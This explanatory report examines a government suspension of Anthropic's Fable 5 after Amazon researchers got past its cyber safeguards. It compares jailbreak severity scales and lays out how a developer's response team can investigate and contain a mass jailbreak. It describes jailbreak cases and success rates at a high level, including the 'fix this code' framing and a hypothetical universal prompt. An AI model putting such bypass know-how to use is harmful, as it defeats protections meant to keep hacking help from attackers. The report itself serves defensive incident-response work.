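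CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is significant because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. If that account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the endorsement covers the safeguards in place when the directive arrived.

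### Was the government right to act first?

On June 12, officials knew that Amazon, a technically competent company, had got past the safeguards within days of release, but they did not have Anthropic's later tests. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and sold the model through its own cloud, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Anthropic had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. If the safeguards had really failed, every hour of delay would have let more people use those abilities to get exploits that nobody could recall, whereas a suspension could be reversed later.

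An official who heard about the Amazon finding could also reasonably have worried that worse jailbreaks would follow. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges within hours, and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS does not describe the Fable 5 jailbreak as universal, and Anthropic maintains that no tester had found a universal one.

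Many security professionals thought the government had overreacted. Moussouris told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the response "seems way out of line" with the research report, because the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask. More than 100 security leaders and experts backed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, they argued that Mythos-class models are good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review. On this view, the suspension took a useful tool from defenders but did not stop attackers from using their own.

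Some critics also doubted the motive. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether national security or "something else" was behind the effort. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military use of its models. An administration official told Axios that the government did not view other models as national security threats. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's comparison, because if GPT-5.5 does the same things without a jailbreak, either it is also a threat or the Amazon finding was not much of a threat.

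A short precautionary hold seems defensible given what officials knew. The order they issued is much harder to defend because it divided users by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone will misuse a jailbreak, and had no built-in end date. The most useful check is to run the same prompts through older models. This should take hours or days, and Anthropic said on June 12 that it had already made such a comparison. The case for acting first weakens once there has been time to test, and the suspension lasted well beyond that point.

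### Four criteria for severity

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In early July it published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if only some of the output works and an expert has to pick out the good parts.
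- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks.

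Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Staff may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. For example, they may raise it if no fix is possible in the near term or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another one.

The Amazon finding and a hypothetical jailbreak illustrate how severity is judged. In the hypothetical case, someone posts a paragraph on a public forum. Anyone who pastes it before a request to Fable 5 gets full Mythos-level help with finding flaws, writing exploits and building malware, usually on the first try.

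| Criterion | Amazon finding | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right | Highest |
| Breadth | Moderate: many pieces of code, but one kind of task | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low: several manual steps | Highest |
| Discoverability | Unclear | Highest |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

If the same paragraph worked only on a weak model that could provide no more information than a public textbook, its capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even though it would still be universal, easy and public. This seems right for deciding how urgently to act, and it would have prevented some trouble in June. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that unlocked help with a biological weapon would need its own measure of capability gain.

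CNAS proposes a slightly different set of four criteria. Universality and diffusion roughly match breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" covers how dangerous the output is and whether attackers could get it elsewhere. The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It measures whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or a multi-step agent task. This is a useful addition because a jailbreak that lasts through an entire agent task may let the model carry out an attack, while one that lasts for a single answer leaves more of the work to the attacker.

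### Where the scoring runs into trouble

The discoverability score for the Amazon finding is unclear because two parts of Anthropic's definition conflict. A technique gets the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. On June 10, "fix this code" arguably met both descriptions. By June 16 the press had widely reported the phrase, so it would have received the maximum score under either part. The model had not changed, and much of the publicity came from the dispute over how serious the jailbreak was. Any score should therefore carry a date, and the response team should revise it when a technique spreads.

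The baseline for capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero today.

A competitor's release can also lower a jailbreak's severity overnight. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but they also cite CAISI's assessment that the model has strong cyber abilities. An attacker who can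 use GLM-5.3 gains less from jailbreaking Fable 5 than they would have in June, so the severity score should fall.

This makes sense for one jailbreak but can mislead over a longer period. Suppose a new model appears every two months, each a little better at hacking than the last, and someone soon jailbreaks each one. Every jailbreak would get a low score because the previous model had already given attackers most of the same abilities. After a year attackers would be much more dangerous, but no single score would have been high enough to worry anyone. A developer would have to track attackers' total capability separately.

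Adding the scores together can also give the same total to jailbreaks that need different responses. If each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, a jailbreak that gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack, but is hard to use and known to one research group, might score 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6. A public trick that gives slight help with a few simple tasks might score 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. The first calls for a quiet, urgent fix and a search for anyone else who has found it, while the second can probably wait for the next classifier update. The levels are also meant to be exponential. If each one is five times as serious as the one below, CJS-4 is 125 times as serious as CJS-1, and a rating that is off by one level misjudges the severity by a factor of five.

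The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped found, published a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It uses four very similar criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other criteria. That should separate the two jailbreaks that scored 6, because the public trick's slight capability gain would limit its score. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

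Relying so heavily on capability gain makes errors in that score matter more, and the developer usually assigns it. Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level is good, but it doesn't help if the initial scores are too low. An assessor who worried about how "fix this code" would perform on harder targets might have given the Amazon finding a 1 instead of a 0. The other three criteria would then have counted, and full marks for discoverability could have raised the total considerably. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a score of 0 because it wanted its model back on sale.

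CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. This would have addressed the main gap in Anthropic's comparison. Government assessors have their own interests, as Warner's question implies, so it would help if they published their reasoning with the score.

Independent researchers can also measure some things without the developer's cooperation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, ranks models by how much it costs to break them. An attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to develop. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and estimated that one would probably cost more than $14,000. They ran this test after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so the result is weak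 evidence about the safeguards in June. A price is harder to dispute than a severity score, but it measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, not how much damage it would do.

Neither Anthropic's draft nor the published accounts of the Forum's framework attach response times to the severity levels. Anthropic promises round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for submitting jailbreaks. For the most severe class, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". In its example of that class, attackers are already using the jailbreak to devastate power grids or banking systems, so the response would come very late. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule instead makes pausing the default. A team could combine the two approaches by acting on a provisional score and relaxing the measures if the final score is lower. The Forum is taking comments on its framework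 until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

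## What must the team know in the first hours of a mass jailbreak?

In the first hours of a mass jailbreak, the response team doesn't know what the technique gets the model to produce or how many people have it. The team is too small to investigate everything, and the technique keeps spreading in the meantime, so the incident lead has to choose a few questions to answer first.

### Choosing the questions

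Military commanders and emergency managers have the same problem, and both write down in advance what their leaders will need to know. The US military calls these items commander's critical information requirements. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), an advice paper from the military's joint training staff, quotes the official definition of them as information the commander has identified as "critical to facilitating timely decision making". Marine Corps University's *MCPP Design and IPB*, a training course, ties one type, the priority intelligence requirement, to a decision that will critically affect the success of the mission. Civilian emergency managers use the term essential elements of information. FEMA's *Essential Elements of Information*, a course page from the US disaster agency, defines them as the key data needed for "situational awareness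 for decision-making" and says they must be specific and measurable.

These definitions suggest that before anyone investigates a question, the lead should ask what the team would do for each likely answer. If the team would do the same thing in every case, the question can wait. For example, if the team would block a jailbreak the same way whoever invented it, nobody should spend the first hour finding out who did.

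Some military headquarters write their information requirements as conditions that, if met, prompt them to consider a particular action. A developer could write, "If the technique works at least one time in ten and the number of accounts using it doubles within six hours, consider blocking it immediately." The military also separates requirements about the adversary and the surroundings from requirements about its own forces. A response team will naturally think about the people using the jailbreak, but it may more easily forget to ask whether an engineer who can change the classifier is awake, or whether an older model has the capacity to take over.

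Joint Staff J7 considers the strictest form of the test, in which information requirements serve only "well-defined decision points", too narrow for senior commanders, because they can't predict every decision they will face and so need a general understanding of the situation. OpenAI's package-server repair, which left the agents' message board unexamined, supports this view. The strict test still seems mostly right for the first hours of a jailbreak, when the decisions are few and easy to list. A reasonable compromise is to leave one investigator without an assigned question, to look for whatever the list has missed.

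The team should list the information it will need before an incident happens. Joint Staff J7 wants staff to develop these requirements during planning rather than in the operations centre, and to revise them as circumstances change. FEMA separates baseline data, such as the number of hospitals in a community, from impact data, such as the number of health facilities that a power cut has closed. An AI developer also needs baseline data, such as how many requests its classifiers block on an ordinary day. Without it, the team can't tell whether today's number is unusual.

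An answer also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Intermediate Emergency Operations Center Functions* (2019), a FEMA course manual, reprints a Seattle Times article about a flood in the small city of Pacific, near Seattle, in December 2009. The Army Corps of Engineers was releasing water from a dam upstream. At about 10 pm the mayor told the county that the river was running into a housing development. A county official said he had passed this on, but the Corps had no record of his call. It first heard about the flooding at about 6:15 the next morning, and it reduced the flow only after the head of its Seattle district flew over the city at about 9 am, about 11 hours after the mayor's warning.

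Each requirement should name who receives the answer as well as who looks for it. If an engineer may suspend accounts without approval, the list of suspicious accounts should go straight to that engineer. Joint Staff J7 warns that senior headquarters slow their subordinates when they delegate a decision but keep asking for the information behind it.

### An invented example

No developer appears to have published a full account of its response to a mass jailbreak, though this is based on a limited search. The closest is Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 suspension, which began with a report from Amazon's researchers rather than with many users. This section therefore uses an invented example.

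At hour 0, someone publicly posts a technique for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The developer sees 100 accounts using it by hour 3, 200 by hour 6, 400 by hour 9 and 800 by hour 12. In those 12 hours, the chatbot handles 10 million conversations.

The number of accounts that have used the technique doubles every three hours. If the team blocks it at hour 6, 200 accounts will have used it, compared with 800 if the block comes at hour 12. At that rate, the total would reach 12,800 by hour 24. Growth must eventually slow because only so many people are interested in the technique, but at hour 12 nobody can tell when.

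The jailbreak is also very hard to see in overall traffic. If each of the 800 accounts used it in five conversations, that would be 4,000 conversations out of 10 million, or one in 2,500. A graph of total usage would look normal. The 800 are only the accounts the developer has seen, so the true number could be much higher.

### Ten information requirements

The table lists ten questions for this example. The times are rough estimates, and a developer with poor logs would need longer.

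| Question | Decision it serves | Where the answer comes from | Likely time | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the technique reproduce, and how often? | Whether to declare an incident | Repeated attempts on a test copy of the live product | Under 1 hour | Never, sometimes or usually |
| Which models and products does it work on? | Where to apply a block, and which model is a safe fallback | The same attempts on every model and product, including those on cloud platforms | 1–3 hours | Yes or no for each |
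| When did it begin? | Which logs to save, and how far back to search them | The date of the post; a log search for its wording | 1–4 hours | The nearest day at first |
| How fast is it spreading? | Whether to act before the investigation is complete | The same log search, run every hour or so | 3–6 hours | Doubling in hours, days or weeks |
| What harmful content came out, and does it add to what is freely available? | How disruptive a measure the team can justify | Specialists reading a sample of answers and trying the same requests elsewhere | 2–6 hours for a first view, days for a firm one | One of a few severity levels |
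| Who is using it? | Whether to suspend accounts or restrict everyone | Account and payment records; the conversations themselves | 3–12 hours | Broad groups, such as the curious and the persistent |
| Is anyone acting on it? | Whether to call the police or warn a possible victim | Conversations, outside reports, the authorities | Days, or never | One credible case is enough |
| What would a block break? | Which block to choose, and whom to exempt | A trial of the block on recent traffic; a list of critical customers | 1–2 hours if the list exists | A rough percentage, but exact names for critical customers |
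| Who else is exposed? | Whom to warn | Attempts on other companies' models; records of cloud and business partners | 2–12 hours | Yes or no for each company |
| Which legal clocks have started? | When to notify authorities and customers | Lawyers, with a prepared list of duties | Under 1 hour | Exact times |

The team should first try to reproduce the jailbreak, because public claims of one are often disputed. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. People can disagree about whether a technique works or whether what it unlocks matters, so testers should save the model's answers as well as count successes. Ten failed attempts may not be enough to rule out a technique, because one that works one time in five will fail all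 ten about one time in nine.

The date of the public post doesn't reliably show when the jailbreak began, because someone may have used the technique privately for weeks before posting it. Those earlier users are probably more worrying than the people who copied it from a forum. Within the first hour or two, the team needs to know roughly how far back its logs go, because some may be about to expire. It can save them all, then work out which ones it needs.

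To measure how fast the jailbreak is spreading, the team has to run the same search each time. If engineers improve the search at hour 8, the count will jump even if nobody new has picked up the technique. Rough numbers are enough, because the team would respond in much the same way to 700 accounts as to 900. It would respond quite differently if the count were doubling every three hours rather than every three weeks.

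Determining how much harm the model's answers could cause takes longer because specialists have to review them and compare them with what other tools provide. A first assessment within a few hours is still valuable because it can distinguish instructions for making weapons from rude jokes.

The developer's records will rarely show whether anyone is acting on what they learned, because a person who has read dangerous instructions can close the chatbot and carry on elsewhere. The team should watch from the start for signs that someone is doing so, but it should not delay other decisions until it knows.

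### What hides the answers

Most of these answers depend on logs, but some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't store their conversations. A classifier can still check those conversations as they happen, but nobody can go back and search them for a technique the developer learns about the next day. The team should record those customers' status as unknown, because it would be a serious mistake to assume they were unaffected, particularly if the people most determined to misuse a model prefer services that keep no records.

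Microsoft advises developers to reconcile their privacy settings with investigators' needs before an incident happens, and expects compromises in both directions. A developer could store the time and the classifier's score for each conversation but not the text. These records would show that something changed at hour 2, but not what people asked. Alternatively, the customer could keep the logs and agree to search them on request. Developers with several safeguards have more places to look. Anthropic, for example, uses offline monitoring in addition to its live classifiers, which may help it find cases that the classifiers missed.

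Resale can also hide the number of people involved. When a company builds an app on another company's model, the model's developer may see one business account for 50,000 people. O'Brien and colleagues note that these second-order users are harder to identify, and that restricting them individually may require rules about checking customers' identities and sharing data. In the invented example, one of the 800 accounts could be such an app, and the number of accounts would then be a poor guide to the number of people. If a cloud company runs the model, it may also hold the logs, in which case the developer has to ask for them.

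Even when the logs exist, staff may not be allowed to read them freely. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) provides the clearest public evidence of how such restrictions slow an investigation, although the incident it describes did not involve jailbreaks. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers.

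The first fault appeared on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault much worse, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Two more faults came with updates on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares the models to run on Google's chips, and this bug sometimes made a model drop the most likely next word.

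Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. These controls kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic's account seems fairly credible because, although the company has an obvious interest in blaming a policy that protects its customers, it puts more of the blame on its own tests, which were too noisy to show the problem.

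Privacy limits would probably hurt a jailbreak investigation more than they hurt the investigation of Claude's bad answers. Users annoyed by those answers reported them, which gave engineers examples to read, but people who use a jailbreak get what they wanted and have no reason to report it. The developer may let staff read conversations that a classifier has flagged, but a successful jailbreak is often one that the classifier missed.

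The faults also affected each platform differently. The routing fault reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect the cloud platforms. The mixture of reports looked like random deterioration with no single cause. In a mass jailbreak, several techniques could easily circulate at once and cause similar confusion, so breaking every count down by model and platform from the start would help.

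The choice of unit can change the picture too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, while the routing fault was active had at least one message go to the wrong server. This is compatible with a small share of requests because programmers send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% risk, someone who sent 45 of them would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message:

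1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30

The real risks were not independent, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. The risks also rose sharply in late August. Still, a team that reported only "0.8% of requests" would have badly understated how many customers had noticed something wrong. For the invented jailbreak, the developer should count accounts as well as conversations.

Cloud platforms delayed the repair as well. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on September 4. The rollout was complete by September 16 on its own service and Google's platform, and by September 18 on Amazon's platform, Bedrock. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status page, marked the incident as resolved on September 17. A company would presumably move faster for a dangerous jailbreak than for a quality problem that barely affected Bedrock. But a fix may be live on the developer's own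 website before it reaches the same model on other platforms, and users can keep jailbreaking the model by switching to one of those platforms.

### What to know before each containment measure

O'Brien and colleagues sort containment measures into five groups, which are restricting users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. They expect developers to combine these measures. Some measures require much more knowledge than others.

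Before suspending accounts, the team has to know which ones are using the technique and whether any belong to a business with customers of its own. Suspension is precise and, for an ordinary user, easy to undo, but in the invented example it would not keep up with the technique's spread. If the team suspended all 400 known accounts at hour 9, another 400 could appear by hour 12, some of them new accounts belonging to the same people. Suspension makes most sense for persistent users who are looking for something dangerous.

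The opposite approach is to keep a list of trusted customers and cut off everyone else. This is useful when the team doesn't know who the attackers are, but somebody must have drawn up the list beforehand. The team also has to be confident that attackers can't take over the accounts on it.

The team needs to know less about users to limit how often they use the model. The developer can cap the number of prompts each person sends per hour, or the number of calls the model makes to other software. But the team must know whether the harm depends on volume. A cap of 20 prompts an hour would seriously hamper someone producing thousands of fake news articles, but not someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen.

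The team has the most options when restricting the model's capabilities and features. To filter requests, it must know how the technique is worded, and users can change the wording. To filter answers, it must know what kind of content is dangerous but not how people are getting it, so an answer filter can also stop variants of the technique that nobody has seen yet. O'Brien and colleagues consider output filters especially suitable for biological and chemical designs. If the technique gradually weakens the model's refusals over a long conversation, the developer can force a new conversation after a set number of messages or reduce how much text the model can take into account at once. If people are using fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain a model for their own purposes, the developer can turn it off.

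Retraining the model so that it no longer helps is slow, and the team needs to understand the problem well enough to test whether the new version is better. Training may also steer the model away from a subject without removing what it knows, so a later jailbreak could bring the same answers back.

Restrictions on use include banning high-stakes applications and stopping the model from browsing the web or using other tools. A ban in the terms of service won't deter people who are already breaking them, and enforcing it requires knowing who the customers are. Removing tools works better if the danger comes from what the model does, such as breaking into a server, but makes little difference if the danger is in the text of its answers. The team therefore has to know which kind of danger it faces.

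Shutdown works against any jailbreak technique, so it requires less knowledge of the jailbreak than any other response. It requires the most knowledge of who would be affected, because O'Brien and colleagues warn that it can break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. The team must know which customers depend on the model, whether they have a fallback, and whether the older model they would fall back to has the same weakness. If that is unclear, the developer may have to withdraw the older model too. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for many people to rely on it, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer withdrew a model that hospitals and emergency services use.

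### Acting before the answers arrive

The team will often have to act before it has all the information it wants. Microsoft allows one hour for initial containment, and the best measures for that hour are quick to undo and do little harm if they prove unnecessary. These usually include a narrow filter, a temporary cap on prompts, a pause on new fine-tuning and a short suspension of the most suspicious accounts. Saving logs is even easier to justify if the team restricts access to them and later deletes what it doesn't need.

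Anthropic did something similar during its 2025 faults. Although it could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 after extensive investigation, it reversed the update on that model. The reversal had little downside, while waiting for proof might have left customers with a faulty model for weeks.

A rough calculation helps when a measure does have a cost. Suppose that at hour 3 of the invented jailbreak, an engineer has a filter that stops the technique but also interrupts one harmless conversation in 1,000. Specialists need three more hours to judge whether the answers are dangerous. If the team waits, another 100 accounts will use the technique. If it acts now, it will interrupt about 2,500 of the 2.5 million conversations in those three hours. Let *p* be the probability that the answers are dangerous, and *h* the harm when one more account gets them, measured in interrupted conversations.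 Acting now is better when

100 × *p* × *h* > 2,500, or *h* > 25 ÷ *p*

If *p* is 10%, the filter is worth switching on when one more account getting dangerous answers is worse than 250 interrupted chats. It obviously is if the answers are instructions for a biological weapon, and probably isn't if they are insults. A person can tell which they are by reading a few, so the team doesn't need the specialists' verdict before it uses the filter. The case for using it would be stronger if the calculation included the 100 accounts that already have the technique.

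Shutting the chatbot down for the same three hours would interrupt all 2.5 million conversations. At the same 10% probability, *h* would have to exceed 250,000 to justify this. Some of the interrupted users might be nurses or emergency dispatchers, and counting each of them as one lost chat would understate the harm. The specialists' opinion could easily change this decision, so it is worth waiting for unless the early signs are very bad.

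A measure can be reversible even if its effects are not. An engineer can restore a model in minutes, but a clinic that lost access during an emergency can't recover the lost time. A public announcement can't be taken back, and it may lead more people to look for the technique. Destroying a model and its data, the most extreme form of shutdown in O'Brien and colleagues' list, would also destroy the evidence.

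Blocking also alerts users that the developer has noticed. They may rephrase the technique, and the search that found 800 accounts will stop finding them. This is a good reason to watch quietly when the developer wants to identify a few skilled attackers, but a weak one in a mass jailbreak, because the technique is already public and the number of users doubles while the team watches. The developer can avoid part of the problem by blocking the answers while still logging the attempts.

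Quick measures also tend to stay in place after the emergency ends. Microsoft treats lists of blocked phrases as triage tools rather than lasting solutions, and wants the team to cover related variants within 24 hours. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, discovers that people are using the extra capacity to run harmful AI agents, and restores the limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers. The limit stays for several months while the company identifies the culprits and adds other restrictions. Keeping it that long may be reasonable, but someone should decide to do so deliberately. When the team imposes a measure without knowing much, it should also set a time, perhaps six hours later, when the incident lead must renew or lift it.

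## How can open questions be made measurable before an incident?

When a temporary measure comes up for renewal, the incident lead will want to know whether the problem is getting worse, which can be hard to tell even with good data. In the invented jailbreak, the log search had found 200 accounts by hour 6 and 800 by hour 12. If it has found 1,300 by hour 18, the total has risen by more than 60% in six hours, but the search found only 500 new accounts in that time, compared with 600 in the six hours before. Engineers can disagree about whether this is worse or better, depending on whether they judge by the total or by the number of new accounts.

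A team can avoid arguing over an open question by giving it a measurable quantity, a deadline, a data source and a rule for settling it. The question also needs an owner and an action for each possible answer, or the team may settle it and then do nothing.

### Narrowing the question

Military intelligence staff often have to turn a commander's broad question into one that a scout or a sensor can answer. The U.S. Army's manual on planning this work, *ATP 2-01* (2014, since updated), describes the steps. In one example, the commander wants to know which hostile cells are carrying out attacks that destabilise an area. The staff first narrow this to where the cells' leaders and supporters operate around three villages. Then they list indicators, which are observable signs such as people renting apartments without living in them. An indicator rarely proves much alone, since people leave apartments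 empty for many reasons. Finally, the staff write specific requirements, each naming an activity and a place, so that they can send someone to look.

An appendix to an older Army manual, *Developing Priority Intelligence Requirements*, shows how to decide which details matter. In its example, an engineer planning an attack asks what kind of obstacles a brigade will meet at its objective. He finds that the enemy is likely to use one of four types and that only type C would change the equipment he brings, so he narrows the question to whether the enemy will use type C. A response team can narrow its own questions by working out which answer would change its plans. According to the appendix, asking specific questions doesn't multiply the work, because a vague question that contains four specific ones takes about as much effort to answer as the four would separately.

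The Army accepts a requirement only if it is necessary, feasible and complete. A complete requirement includes the latest time at which the answer is still useful, allowing for the time people need to process it, pass it on and decide. If a feature must be off by hour 20, and deciding and switching it off take 90 minutes in total, the team needs the answer by hour 18.5.

Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025) report in *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* that Army headquarters, despite having a manual, still write priority requirements that are too broad for daily work and update them too rarely. They blame this partly on unclear responsibilities, which is a good reason to name a person responsible for each question.

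Forecasting websites have a similar problem, because their users can't score a prediction if they disagree about what happened. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling meat grown from animal cells. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as a "restaurant" or as "regularly" selling something, and an arbiter had to settle it. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the forecasting website Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, name a data source, and plan for edge cases and for the source disappearing. The guidelines also include forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly could say definitively if the event occurred. The question "Is it getting worse?" fails this test because a clairvoyant who saw the figure of 1,300 still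 wouldn't know how to answer.

At hour 12 of the invented jailbreak, the team could write the following question.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the team have seen more than 1,600 accounts using the technique by hour 18? |
| Quantity | Different accounts that the log search has matched to the technique since hour 0 |
| Population | All customers of the developer's own service, except testers and customers whose conversations it does not store |
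| Deadline | Hour 18, with the answer due 30 minutes later |
| Data source | The log search, in the version the team was using at hour 12 |
| Rule | 1,601 or more means yes; if the search breaks and nobody can repair it in time, the team also acts as if the answer were yes |
| Owner | One named investigator runs the search, and someone who does not manage the product confirms the result |
| If yes | Operations staff switch off file uploads, which the technique depends on |
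| If no | Uploads stay on, and the team sets a new question for hour 24 |

If the number of accounts kept doubling every three hours, it would reach 3,200 by hour 18. A count of 1,600 at hour 18 would mean the number had doubled once in six hours instead of twice. The total can only rise, so if it passes 1,600 at hour 15, the answer is already yes and the team should act then.

The threshold depends on what the team will tolerate. Suppose engineers expect a permanent fix at hour 30. If 1,600 accounts keep doubling every six hours, there will be 6,400 by then. If 1,300 accounts keep growing at the rate of the last six hours, there will be about 3,400. A lead who would accept 3,400 to keep uploads working, but not 6,400, has a reason to set the threshold near 1,600.

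Waiting until hour 18 still gives several hundred more people time to use the technique, so a threshold like this suits only disruptive measures.

### Forecasting the answer

At hour 12 the lead asks two responders how likely the answer is to be yes. One says 30% and the other 60%. The action still depends on the count, but the forecasts help the team prepare. A serious chance of a yes justifies drafting a notice to customers and finding out who can switch off uploads at night.

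The count at hour 18 is 1,300, so the answer is no and uploads stay on. The team can now score the forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for rain forecasts that people now use widely. For a yes-or-no question, the usual modern version is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

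(0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

(0.60 − 0)² = 0.36

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and would give 0.18 and 0.72 instead of 0.09 and 0.36. Scores from two teams are comparable only if both use the same version.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was worried that forecasters would play the scoring system rather than say what they believed. His score discourages this. Suppose a responder believes that a yes is 60% likely. If she says 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which is worse. In general, if she believes *p* and says *f*, her expected score is

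(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She controls only the first term, and it is smallest when she says exactly what she believes.

One case is weak evidence of who forecasts better. The responder who said 60% also gave a no a 40% chance. If the lead initially thought the two were equally likely to be the one who understood the situation better, the result should move him to about 64% in favour of the one who said 30% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.4)).

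A longer record is more useful. Suppose the true chance is 30% on each of a series of unrelated questions, and each responder gives the same forecast every time. The one who says 60% will still have the better score 30% of the time after one question, about 15% of the time after ten, and about 1% of the time after 50. A developer can collect questions from small incidents and exercises. Ten questions about the same jailbreak provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones, because one mistake about how fast it spreads would distort all the forecasts.

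A record of past estimates can also show a habit that no single estimate would. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained only about half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. An incident lead who saw the same pattern in a responder's estimates could discount that responder's most confident warnings.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Suppose the count at hour 18 had been 1,700. Someone responsible for the product might argue that many of the accounts belong to curious people, that 1,600 was an arbitrary number, and that the team could wait until hour 24. Some of this may be true, but it was also true at hour 12, when nobody knew whether the count would pass 1,600. People who argue about a threshold after seeing the result tend to choose one that suits them. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question is open and normally records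 any it makes. A response team may have better reasons to change a question, because it learns about the incident as it goes, but it can record who changed what and why, and apply the change to the next deadline.

Writing questions before an incident also shows what the logs must contain. For example, a developer that keeps only classifier scores can't count the accounts that used a particular wording. If it discovers this before an incident, it has time to store more data or choose a question it can answer from the scores.

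The team can fill in most numbers only once an incident begins, but it can prepare question templates beforehand. The templates below cover three kinds of incident. Their thresholds are illustrative, and each developer would need to set its own.

| Incident | Question | Data source | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass jailbreak | Will the number of accounts seen using the technique double within six hours? | A log search that stays the same throughout | Switch off the feature the technique depends on |
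| Mass jailbreak | Does the technique work on the fallback model in at least 3 of 50 attempts within the next hour? | Attempts on a test copy, with two people judging the answers | Do not move customers to that model |
| Harmful model update | Within 24 hours, will raters find at least twice as many harmful answers from the new version as from the old one? | 500 answers from each version, with the version hidden from the raters | Restore the old version |
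| Harmful model update | Will at least 3 of 10 testers, working separately, report the same troubling change on the first day? | Written notes from the testers | Stop the rollout |
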